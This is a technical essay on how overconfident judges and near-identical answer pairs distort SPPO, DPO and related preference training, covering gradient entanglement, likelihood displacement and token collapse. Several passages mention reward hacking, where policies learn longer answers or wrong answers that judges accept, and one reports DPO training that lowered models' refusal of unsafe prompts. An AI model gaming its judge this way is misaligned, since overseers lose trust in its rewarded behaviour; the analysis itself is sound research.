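A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the prompt and the text so far. SPPO multiplies every term in that sum by the same factor, whether or not the token affected the verdict. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO also gives every token the same weight.

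Consider two of the paraphrases:

- "Ice floats because it is less dense than water."
- "Ice floats because its density is lower than water's."

The two answers begin with the same three words after the same text, so the gradients for those words are identical. At the start of a round, the combined push on them is proportional to the sum of the two targets. With targets of +400 and −400, the sum is zero, so the shared opening gets no net push.

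The answers diverge at "it" and "its". If the judge prefers the first answer, the update makes "it" more likely after "Ice floats because" and "its" less likely. Later words such as "is" and "than" appear in both answers, but they follow different text, so their gradients differ and need not cancel. *GAW-PO* (2026) therefore compares the gradients themselves, and criticises an earlier method for treating a token as shared whenever it appears in the other answer, regardless of context.

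The update from a near-identical pair may therefore spread well beyond the words that matter. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined DPO on pairs of structured data records that differed only in a few labels. They argue that much of the update can go to formatting instead of the labels that make a record right or wrong, and they call this gradient dilution. Since the gradients cancel before the first difference, the dilution has to come from the text after it.

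The targets for winner and loser need not be opposite, however. Suppose the judge ties four of the paraphrases but is certain that each of them beats the fifth. The four have win rates of 0.6 and the fifth has 0.1, so the targets are +100 and −400. The combined push on the shared opening is now −300, and training makes "Ice floats because" less probable although every answer begins that way. If one paraphrase beats four tied ones, the targets are +400 and −100, and the shared opening gets a push of +300. An unbalanced verdict can therefore change text that the judge had no reason to favour or reject. (Training on similar pairs can also make the winner itself less probable, even when the verdict is correct.)

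Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against the average of its group, has a similar problem. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *DaGRPO* that the net push on a token shared by two answers depends on the sum of the answers' scores, each divided by that answer's length. They found that when a small Qwen model gave eight answers to one prompt, the answers' gradients pointed in different or even opposite directions for some parameters. They argue that these conflicts make the model "unlearn" useful patterns and make training oscillate.

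Exact cancellation leaves the shared text alone, so it can't make a model unlearn anything, and any harm must come from incomplete cancellation. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) finds that the signals on a shared opening cancel exactly when a GRPO group has two answers. In larger groups, uneven numbers of winners and losers and the adjustment for length leave a small remainder, whose sign varies randomly from step to step. SPPO makes no adjustment for length, so at the start of a round only unequal targets leave a remainder.

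Learning to write "it" instead of "its" in one sentence is harmless, but the effect over thousands of prompts depends on whether the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge tends to favour the longer wording, the effects of its errors add up and the policy learns to write longer answers, which is reward hacking. If the errors are arbitrary, their effects largely cancel out, and the near-identical pairs mostly add noise to the updates.

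### Choosing the best and worst of five

SPPO's selection rule makes the judge's errors matter more. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations q and n. On average, the fraction of the top-ranked answer's lead that reflects real quality is

q² / (q² + n²)

If quality varies twice as much as the error, 80% of the lead is real, but if it varies half as much, only 20% is. For paraphrases of equal quality, the whole lead is error. Picking the best and worst of five is a sensible way to find a clear contrast when answers differ, but when they are nearly identical it selects the two on which the judge made the largest errors in opposite directions.

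The earlier case of five equally good answers with purely random scores, where the judge is only moderately overconfident, gives a rough estimate of how much this adds. If the answers sit at their expected positions in the ranking, their SPPO targets are about +235, +106, 0, −106 and −235. The average size of these targets is 136, but SPPO trains on the top and bottom answers, whose targets have size 235. Selection therefore makes the push about 1.7 times as strong as that on a typical answer.

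Sampling more answers would make this worse, because an extreme error by the judge becomes more likely. The largest of five standard normal errors is 1.16 on average, and the largest of sixteen is 1.77. More samples do, however, give a more precise estimate of how each answer fares against the policy.

The selection rule isn't essential to SPPO. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can train on all five answers, but they chose two to allow a fair comparison with earlier work on DPO. When they tested sampling noise by estimating win rates from fewer answers, they still picked the winner and loser from five, so the test provides little evidence about how much harm the selection does.

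### DPO and IPO on the same pair

The versions of DPO and IPO that Wu and colleagues tested use only the judge's choice of winner, not the margin. SPPO's advantage over them on near-ties mostly disappears when the judge is overconfident.

| Method | Near-identical pair, calibrated judge | Near-identical pair, overconfident judge | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | No initial push | Strong push | At a target for each answer |
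| DPO | Full push towards the nominal winner | The same | It weakens but never reaches zero |
| IPO | Full push towards the nominal winner | The same | At a fixed gap between the log-ratios |

In DPO, the weight on a pair is β · σ(−β · gap), where the gap is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The gap is zero at the start of a round, so every pair begins with a weight of β/2, whether the judge gave the winner 51% or 99%. The weight then falls as the gap grows, but slowly if β is small. At β = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues list, a gap of 100 reduces the weight by only about 5%.

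Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's penalty for leaving the reference policy weakens as preferences approach certainty. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy under DPO's objective never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty is meant to be.

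This can happen even when the real preference isn't certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of an answer that people prefer 80% of the time but that, by chance, wins all of the few recorded comparisons. Near-identical answers are a more extreme case, because the true figure is 50% and a single recorded verdict makes it look like 100%.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tested DPO and its proposed remedy, IPO, on three possible actions, with one comparison for each pair and all comparisons consistent with a single ranking. After up to 18,000 updates, DPO always converged to the top-ranked action, at every penalty strength tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. These were tiny problems without a language model, and training a real model for a single pass would stop far short of convergence to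 one answer.

IPO avoids the infinite difference by setting a fixed target of 1/(2τ) for the gap between the log-ratios, where τ is the strength of the penalty. If there are two actions, one of which always wins, and the reference policy chooses each half the time, IPO's solution chooses the winner with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

SPPO's targets are also finite, but a finite target restrains the policy only if the policy can get near it. At η = 1000, the targets do little to restrain the policy. The equivalent penalty is τ = 0.001, at which IPO would choose the winner with a probability indistinguishable from 1.

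A fixed gap also suits near-identical answers poorly, because any gap is too large when the true difference is zero. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which amplifies the training signal where the true difference is small.

Pairwise methods can use the margin, though. The algorithm in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each pair partly by how far the judged preference is from one half. Its updates match those of an online form of IPO, apart from a constant factor and a cap on their size. Given graded probabilities, such a method could distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference, but an overconfident judge would distort its updates in the same way as SPPO's.

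### Does overconfidence make training noisier?

Chen and colleagues argue that large targets on ambiguous pairs destabilise training by increasing the variance of the gradient, or how much it changes between batches. They report no gradient measurements, but the formula supports part of the argument, since a near-identical pair that should contribute nothing at the start of a round instead contributes in proportion to its false margin.

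But larger gradients don't necessarily produce larger steps. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues name their optimiser, but language models are commonly trained with Adam or a similar method, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If a judge doubled every margin, the gradients and the divisor would both roughly double, so the steps would hardly change.

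A uniform change of scale could still matter if log-ratios came close to their targets, because a larger target would then keep the push going for longer. At η = 1000 they mostly stay far away. Expanding the squared error shows why:

(log-ratio − η · m)² = (log-ratio)² − 2 · η · m · log-ratio + constant

The squared log-ratio restrains the policy, and the middle term pushes it. With a target of 400 and a log-ratio of 10, the squared log-ratio is 100 and the middle term is 8,000, so the restraint is negligible. Doubling the target would double the push, but Adam would largely cancel that increase, and the restraint would still be negligible.

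Adam can't correct a change in the relative weight of different pairs. Suppose 16 of the 64 pairs in a batch are near-identical and get targets of ±400, while the other 48 have real differences and get ±309. If equal targets produced gradients of equal size in unrelated directions, the 16 pairs would supply about 36% of the batch's squared gradient. Because Adam keeps the overall step about the same size, this noise would shrink the part of the step that comes from the 48 useful pairs by about a fifth.

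This probably overstates the effect for the most similar pairs. When two answers have opposite targets, their gradients cancel on any shared opening, so two long answers that differ only in their last sentence produce a small gradient even if the judge is certain. Paraphrases that differ from the first word have no shared opening on which gradients can cancel. Pairs with the same meaning but different wording throughout are therefore likely to add the most noise.

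Wu and colleagues' test with fewer answers offers some indirect evidence that the scale of the targets matters little. When they estimated win rates from only the winner and loser, no win rate could exceed 0.75, which limited targets to ±250 instead of ±400. The final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was almost unchanged, though the uncorrected win rate was 28.2% rather than 31.0% and the answers were about 9% shorter. The change also altered the relative weights of the pairs and made the two targets exactly opposite, so the test did not isolate the effect of scale, but there was no sign that smaller targets improved training.

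## Why can training on similar pairs damage a model even when the label is right?

Better calibration would not make every similar pair safe. For example, two calculations might differ only in giving 408 or 418 for 17 × 24. Even if the judge rightly prefers 408, training on the pair can make the correct answer less probable, because the network computes the two answers in nearly the same way and cannot easily raise the probability of one while lowering that of the other. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from DPO and related losses. SPPO's fixed targets should prevent the most extreme damage, but probably not the milder kinds.

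### Answers that differ by one token

Pal and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO tends to lower the winner's probability when the two answers are only a few edits apart. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one DPO update does to each token of such a pair. They consider two answers of equal length that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle:

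- Before the difference, the gradients cancel and nothing changes.
- At the difference, the log-probability of the winner's token rises in proportion to 1 − p + q, where p and q are the probabilities of the winner's and the loser's token at that point.
- After the difference, the winner's tokens become less probable, although the loser contains the same ones.

The fall after the difference comes from text that follows two slightly different openings. The update raises the shared words after the winner's opening and lowers them after the loser's. Because the openings are so alike, each push also affects the other answer. Yuan and colleagues assume, as Pal and colleagues did, that the shared words are easier to predict after the winner's opening. A token that is already probable has a small gradient, so the upward push is the weaker of the two. (If the words were easier to predict after the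 loser's opening, the effect would reverse.)

Suppose only two tokens are possible at each later position, and the shared one has a probability of 0.9 in the winner and 0.6 in the loser. If p and q are equal, the shared token's log-probability in the winner falls by 0.06 for every 1 gained by the token where the responses differ. Seventeen such shared tokens are enough to cancel the gain. Training a model to prefer the correct digit early in a long calculation could therefore make the whole correct calculation less probable.

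Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, a very small language model, to label the sentiment of short posts. The winner always gave the true label. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", DPO made the correct one more probable. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", DPO made the correct one less probable, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Since every label was right, the shared words must have caused the fall.

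### Gradient entanglement

The same reasoning applies to any pair. Write a for the gradient of the winner's log-probability and b for the gradient of the loser's. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

winner: C · (‖a‖² − a·b)

loser: C · (a·b − ‖b‖²)

where C is a positive number. The inner product a·b is large when the same changes to the network raise both answers, as they tend to do when the answers share many tokens. The gap between winner and loser grows by C · ‖a − b‖², which is never negative, so the loss improves whatever happens to each answer. The winner itself becomes more probable only if a·b is smaller than ‖a‖².

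For example, if ‖a‖² = 4, ‖b‖² = 9 and a·b = 5, the winner changes by −1 and the loser by −4, in units of C. The gap grows by 3, but both answers become less probable. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They found that the loser often has the larger gradient, so both answers often become less probable together. When the winner has the larger gradient, both can become more probable instead, which is a problem if the loser is harmful.

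The formula is an approximation that assumes a very small training step. In the sentiment experiment, a·b stayed below ‖a‖² even for the answers with shared endings, so the winner's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too loose.

DPO can raise the winner's probability, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts the stronger claim that it inevitably lowers it. The argument is that the average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and cannot be negative. This holds for answers drawn at random from the starting policy, but a winner picked as the best of five is not a random draw, so winners can become more probable while the average falls. The argument does show that a policy's old answers become less probable on average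 whenever the policy changes, so such a fall is not by itself a sign of damage.

### Likelihood displacement

If the winner and the loser both lose probability, other answers must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

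Their simplest test used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the answers that became more likely.

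A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state with that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the winner's vector and the loser's. The vectors for the winner "No" and the loser "Never" presumably share a large component that represents a negative reply, and the subtraction removes it. The remaining direction may align only weakly with "No" and may even favour "Yes".

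For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. Add up the hidden states at every position of the winner to get H⁺, and do the same for the loser to get H⁻. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high CHES score means the winner's log-probability falls further. To test this, Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The winners' log-probabilities rose in the low-scoring groups and fell further in each higher-scoring group. Neither edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden states predicted the falls.

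So the similarity that matters is similarity inside the model being trained, summed over whole answers. Two answers can share most of their words without being at risk. Chen and colleagues measured similarity with separate encoders, which Razin and colleagues did not test, so the pairs above 0.9 in their plots are not necessarily the ones most prone to displacement. (S-SPPO also contains a latent-repulsion term, which acts on the policy's own representations of the two answers.)

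### Is the label or the similarity to blame?

Razin and colleagues' largest experiment resembles SPPO's set-up. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, then trained each model on its own answers with DPO to make it refuse. They labelled a refusal as better than a compliant answer, and used PairRM to pick the winner when both answers were of the same type. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

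The training was meant only to teach the models to refuse, but it made them refuse less. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Choosing the winner at random between answers of the same type gave similar results, so PairRM's mistakes were not responsible for the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES, refusal rates rose.

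A wrong label on a similar pair gives the policy an update it should not have received, but even a correct label can do damage, because the update may raise the probability of other answers instead of the winner. In the refusal experiment, it made little difference which refusal won, because training the policy to prefer either one over the other was harmful.

A more accurate choice of winner would not have helped DPO. SPPO could do better, because a calibrated judge would score two equally good refusals as a tie, which would set their targets to zero. But calibration can't remove the push on the answers 408 and 418, because the correct verdict there is nearly certain. Overconfidence increases the number of similar pairs that push on the policy, and their similarity determines the direction of each push.

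Displacement on this scale is probably unusual. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement there may mostly be benign. Most questions have many acceptable answers that can gain the lost probability, whereas probability lost by a refusal can go to its opposite, a compliant answer.

### Squeezing towards the most likely token

Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when training lowers one token's probability, most of that probability moves to the token that is already the most likely. This further effect comes from the way a model turns token scores into probabilities.

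Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training pushes the last one down. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The middle token has lost two fifths of its probability, although training did not target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when one token already dominates and when the token being pushed down was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that already have a low probability under the model.

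Ren and Sutherland followed the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs. Over eight passes, the log-probabilities of the answers they tracked, including paraphrases of the winning answer, fell. Meanwhile, the combined log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position rose from −113 to −63. They suggest that a policy concentrated in this way is more likely to repeat phrases, which would be a form of degeneration because the text becomes less fluent.

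To check whether unlikely losers were part of the problem, they fine-tuned a model on both the winners and the losers before running DPO, so that the losers were no longer unlikely. This weakened the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

Squeezing and likelihood displacement can predict opposite results, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as two names for one effect. In the "No" and "Never" experiment, "No" was by far the most likely token, so squeezing alone should have raised its probability, but the probability fell almost to zero. Ren and Sutherland's rules describe what happens when training changes the token scores directly, whereas Razin and colleagues also let the hidden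 state and the token vectors change.

### Collapse onto a single token

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme loss of fluency. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers to each driving situation by the severity of the physical consequences. Their loss compares the answers' average log-probabilities per token, without a reference model. After 504 updates, the model put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. Yet almost every text it generated degenerated into repetitions of the fragment "textt".

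The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse within six times the original number of updates. Twelve settled on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B remained nearly as fluent as before, even after six times as many updates. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B also didn't collapse, but they received only three times as many updates, so they might have collapsed later.

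To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the model's final hidden states on the same text before and after training. They split each change into an average over all positions, which they call the common-mode offset, and a remainder specific to each position. The offset was nearly the same from prompt to prompt, and it pointed in nearly the same direction for winners and losers, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

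In the four collapsed models that Li and colleagues examined, adding the offset to the original model's hidden states lowered the log-probabilities of winners and losers by 15 to 65 nats per token. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a fall of 15 nats divides a probability by about 3 million. The gap between winners and losers changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. A loss that depends only on the gap barely changes under such a shift, so the shift can keep growing while the ranking improves.

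Four interventions support the conclusion that the offset causes the collapse:

- **Isolating it.** The offset alone, added to the original model's hidden states, made the repeated token the top choice at nearly every position of the losing answers. The remainder alone rarely did.
- **Hiding it from the loss.** When Li and colleagues subtracted the offset before computing the losers' part of the loss, the Llama-2 model did not collapse onto a token.
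- **Transplanting it.** Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model produced the collapse on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not.
- **Removing it.** Subtracting half of its effect on the token scores from the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

The repaired model wrote normal text but still did not produce the answer format, so removing the offset undid the damage without completing the training. Li and colleagues also found that a token takes over only when the offset raises its score by more than the lead of the original model's top-scoring token. In 510 checkpoints, no token took over most positions while the median ratio of that increase to that lead was below one.

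Li and colleagues then compared DPO, their own per-token loss and SimPO on UltraFeedback pairs, again starting from Llama-2-7B. SimPO is a relative of DPO that also averages over tokens and has no reference model. The last column below gives the share of prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss | Training budget | Gap at which the push fades (nats per token) | Repetitive or nearly empty outputs | Preferred to starting model |
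|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Standard DPO did not collapse. It sums the log-ratios over the whole answer, so a small gap at each token is enough to make the loss low. Its reference model was not the reason, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference. DPO also produced a shared offset, but it was small and favoured no particular token.

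At the ordinary budget, few of SimPO's outputs repeated themselves, but many were strings of unrelated words, which standard repetition counts miss. When SimPO started from an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, it did not collapse even at three times the budget. Its answers still got worse, and the reward model scored them higher than the starting model's on only 34% of prompts. This case is the most relevant to SPPO, which also starts from instruction-tuned models.

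The study provides less evidence about near-identical answers, because Li and colleagues varied the loss, the model and the amount of training, but not the similarity of the answers. Even fine-tuning on good answers alone produced a shared offset, though no collapse. The study does provide evidence that a loss based only on the difference between two answers can fail to penalise a change common to both.

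### Which of these effects should SPPO share?

SPPO's loss does not look only at the difference. Take a pair with targets +T and −T, and write r⁺ and r⁻ for the two log-ratios, d for their difference and s for their average. The loss can then be rearranged as

(r⁺ − T)² + (r⁻ + T)² = ½ · (d − 2T)² + 2s²

The term in d is IPO's loss with a target gap of 2T. The term 2s² penalises moving both answers in the same direction, and IPO and DPO have no such penalty.

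At the start of a round, s and the penalty are both zero. SPPO's first update therefore points in the same direction as DPO's, and an entangled pair can lower the winner's probability as it can under DPO. The penalty grows only as the log-probabilities of the two answers move in the same direction. In the earlier numerical example, with T = 400 and unchanged gradients, the winner's log-probability would fall by about 10 nats and the loser's by about 72 before the winner's began to recover. SPPO's single pass may well end before then.

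The penalty should be much more effective against a full collapse. Suppose a 450-token answer, roughly the length in the SPPO experiments, lost 15 nats of log-probability per token. Its log-ratio would be −6,750, while the lowest target SPPO sets with five samples is −400. The loss would push both answers' log-ratios back up long before that point. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not test SPPO.

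There are reasons for caution. Li and colleagues did test N-DPO, which holds the answers' length-adjusted probabilities near those of the reference model. On the driving lists at three times the budget, 78% of the displaced probability still went to a single token, and 18% of outputs were degenerate. SPPO also isn't as gentle as textbook DPO. A target gap of 800 nats over 450 tokens is about 1.8 nats per token, closer to SimPO's 2.4 than to DPO's 0.3. (The same goes for DPO with a very small β. At the 0.001 that Chen and colleagues list, its push would fade only at about 11 nats per token.)

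The one direct test is encouraging. Yuan and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on human comparisons of summaries. On held-out data, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summaries, whereas SPPO raised the probability of the preferred summaries and lowered that of the rejected ones.

However, Yuan and colleagues' explanation for this result has a gap, because they derive SPPO's advantage from a version of the loss that uses the answer's log-probability instead of its log-ratio to the old policy. In that version, the upward push on the winner is stronger than the downward push on the loser from the first step, whereas in the actual loss the two start out equal. They do not list their SPPO settings, so it is unclear which version they ran. Their test also does not cover near-identical answers from SPPO's own pipeline, because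 the summaries were not sampled from the policy or sorted by similarity.

Ren and Sutherland, in the October 2024 version of their paper, say that SPPO avoids squeezing because it has no large negative gradient. This doesn't follow from the loss they print, whose gradient initially pushes the loser down as strongly as it pushes the winner up. A better reason to expect less squeezing is that SPPO samples its losers from the current policy, so they are rarely very improbable. This may not remove the problem altogether. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which draws new answers at every update, and still proposes a score for detecting harmful tokens in advance.

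SPPO also has its own weakness. When the two targets don't add up to zero, the penalty pulls s towards their average instead of towards zero. This happened to the shared opening in the earlier case, where four tied paraphrases all beat a fifth, and it can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. If four of five samples correctly give 408 and the fifth gives 418, the targets are again +100 and −400, so the loss also pushes down the correct steps that the two answers share. Training on all five answers would remove this imbalance, because the five targets always add up to zero.

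## How do a judge's errors build up over repeated rounds?

If a judge favours one of two equivalent wordings in every round, even slightly, the errors add up until the policy uses only that wording. Overconfidence makes this happen sooner. In experiments with related training methods, policies also learned to produce wrong answers that judges accepted, and errors grew much faster when the judge changed along with the policy. SPPO never updates its judge, so it should avoid that faster growth.

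### Two paraphrases and a fixed judge

Take two paraphrases of the same correct answer, and suppose the judge gives the first a 95% chance of beating the second. If the first makes up a share x of the policy's answers and the second makes up the rest, their win rates are

first: 0.5x + 0.95(1 − x)

second: 0.05x + 0.5(1 − x)

The difference is 0.45 for every x. In the exact multiplicative-weights update, log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The log-odds between the paraphrases (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) therefore grow by 0.45η every round, even as one wording takes over.

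For any other verdict, the log-odds grow by η times how far the judge's probability is from one half. The table shows the favoured wording's share at η = 1, starting from an even split.

| Judge's probability for the favoured wording | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 51% | 54% | 62% | 99% |
| 75% | 56% | 68% | 92% | over 99.9% |
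| 95% | 61% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The larger the judge's error, the faster one wording takes over. Reducing the judge's probability from 95% to 55% makes the takeover nine times slower, but only an exact tie prevents it.

At η = 1000, the exact update would complete the takeover in one round. SPPO training stops far short of its targets in practice, so a small η probably better approximates how much one round changes the policy.

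SPPO's convergence theorem concerns the average of all the policies, which would change more slowly than the latest policy. In the 95% case, the three policies that generate the answers in rounds one to three use the first wording 61% of the time on average. The policy produced by round three, which Wu and colleagues would keep, uses it 79% of the time.

This example assumes that the judge compares the same two answers repeatedly. SPPO uses each prompt in only one round, so errors can build up only if they follow a pattern that carries over to other prompts, such as a preference for longer answers or for a certain phrasing. PairRM doesn't change between rounds, so any such pattern in its verdicts doesn't either.

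Random errors add up more slowly than consistent ones. If a coin flip decided which wording the judge favoured in each round, 100 rounds would typically move the log-odds about as far as ten rounds of consistent errors. The policy's outputs would still become less varied, because one wording dominates whenever the log-odds are far from zero in either direction.

A wording that becomes rare is also hard to recover. If the policy uses it 1% of the time, it appears among five samples for only about one prompt in 20. For the other prompts, the judge can't compare it with other wordings, so even a corrected judge could do little to bring it back.

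### A duplicate can help one answer overtake another

Now add a different answer, C, which is exactly as good as the two paraphrases, and suppose the judge correctly calls it a tie with both. If the favoured paraphrase has a share p₁ and the other has a share p₂, the win rates are

favoured paraphrase: 0.5 + 0.45p₂

other paraphrase: 0.5 − 0.45p₁

C: 0.5

The favoured paraphrase ties with C but has a higher win rate because it also beats its duplicate, while C has no duplicate to beat. If all three start with a third of the probability, the win rates are 0.65 for the favoured paraphrase, 0.35 for its duplicate and 0.5 for C.

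What happens to C depends on the step size. Repeating the exact update until the shares settle gives:

| Step size η | Favoured paraphrase | Other paraphrase | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| 10 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| 1000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With very small steps, the favoured paraphrase gains exactly the probability that the other one loses, so C stays at one third. The policy's wording becomes less varied, but it expresses each meaning as often as before, so the change is mostly harmless. With larger steps, the favoured paraphrase also gains probability from C, which shifts the policy from C's meaning towards that of the paraphrases, even though the judge never preferred either meaning. This could matter a great deal if, for example, C presented a different and equally defensible view.

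SPPO's approximation of log Z happens to keep the loss from directly lowering C's probability here. At η = 1000, the exact update would give C a target of about −149 in the first round, but replacing log Z with η/2 makes the target zero.

Selecting two answers out of five works against C in another way. Suppose the five samples are the favoured paraphrase, three other paraphrases and C, and that the judge ties every pair except those that match the favoured paraphrase against another paraphrase. The favoured paraphrase then has a win rate of 0.77, C has 0.5 and the other three have 0.41 each. SPPO trains on the favoured paraphrase, with a target of +270, and on one of the other three, with a target of −90. It leaves out C, which is in the middle of the ranking, so no term in the loss counteracts a fall in C's probability if the favoured paraphrase gains at its expense.

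### A narrower policy learns more from near-ties

As a policy loses variety, two samples are more likely to have the same meaning. Suppose a policy gives four different answers to a prompt equally often. Two samples then have the same meaning 25% of the time, and all five samples do so 0.4% of the time. If training raises one answer to 70% and reduces the others to 10% each, these figures rise to 52% and 17%.

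When all five samples mean the same thing and are equally good, any margin between the winner and the loser is the judge's error. A narrower policy therefore gets a larger share of its training signal from near-ties, even if the judge has not become worse.

The earlier formula for the fraction of the top answer's lead that is real gives a similar result, because that fraction falls as the answers become closer in quality.

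Some of this narrowing is desirable, since a policy that learns to avoid bad answers will also produce more similar answers. But the policy then has less to learn from later rounds, which contain proportionally more noise, so there is reason to expect diminishing returns from an overconfident judge. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the experiments described below tests it.

### What the equilibrium does with duplicates

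Chen and colleagues argue that overconfident verdicts destabilise self-play and keep it from converging to a meaningful equilibrium. With exact updates, however, the policy in the two-paraphrase example converges smoothly to an equilibrium where an arbitrary wording has all the probability.

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, have worked out how this equilibrium treats duplicates in general. They treat the answers as candidates and choose one at random, with probabilities given by the equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the majority margins. They call this distribution a maximal lottery, which is the same as the von Neumann winner.

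Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that, under mild background conditions, this is the only rule that satisfies two requirements:

- If two groups of voters would both accept a particular lottery, the combined group must accept it as well.
- Adding variants of one option must not change the probability of any other option. The variants share the original's probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

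Two options are variants, or clones, if they compare in the same way with every other option. When there are only two options, a maximal lottery puts all the probability on the one the majority prefers, and an exact tie allows any split. So if even a slight majority prefers one clone to the other, that clone gets all the probability assigned to the pair.

In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the probability. Suppose A comes in two wordings, and the judge strongly favours one over the other but treats them alike in comparisons with B and C. B and C still get a third each, but the favoured wording gets all of A's third, which eliminates the other wording.

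Training for a few rounds does not give the same protection. In the example with two paraphrases and a tied answer C, every mix of the favoured paraphrase and C is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium does not determine C's share. If C instead beats each paraphrase 51% of the time, the equilibrium puts all the probability on C. But at η = 1, starting from equal shares, the favoured paraphrase first pulls ahead by beating its duplicate, and C needs about 75 rounds to catch up, while SPPO runs only three.

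The protection also fails if the judge rates the paraphrases inconsistently against other answers. If it gives one paraphrase a 90% chance of beating C and the other only a 10% chance, the paraphrases no longer count as clones. The first now beats both other answers and gets all the probability at equilibrium. The policy therefore favours one meaning over the other because the judge is sensitive to wording, although people consider the two meanings equally good.

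Some loss of variety would occur even with a perfect judge. If people truly prefer one answer to each alternative 51% of the time, the equilibrium gives only that answer. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. A narrow policy alone is therefore not evidence that the judge is overconfident. Overconfidence contributes specifically by turning true ties, for which the game would allow any mix, into wins.

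Reward models have a related weakness. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that adding near-duplicates to a set of compared answers can change the rewards that standard methods learn, even when the preferences themselves stay the same. They proved that the learned reward r satisfies

average win rate in the data = λ · r + average win rate predicted by r

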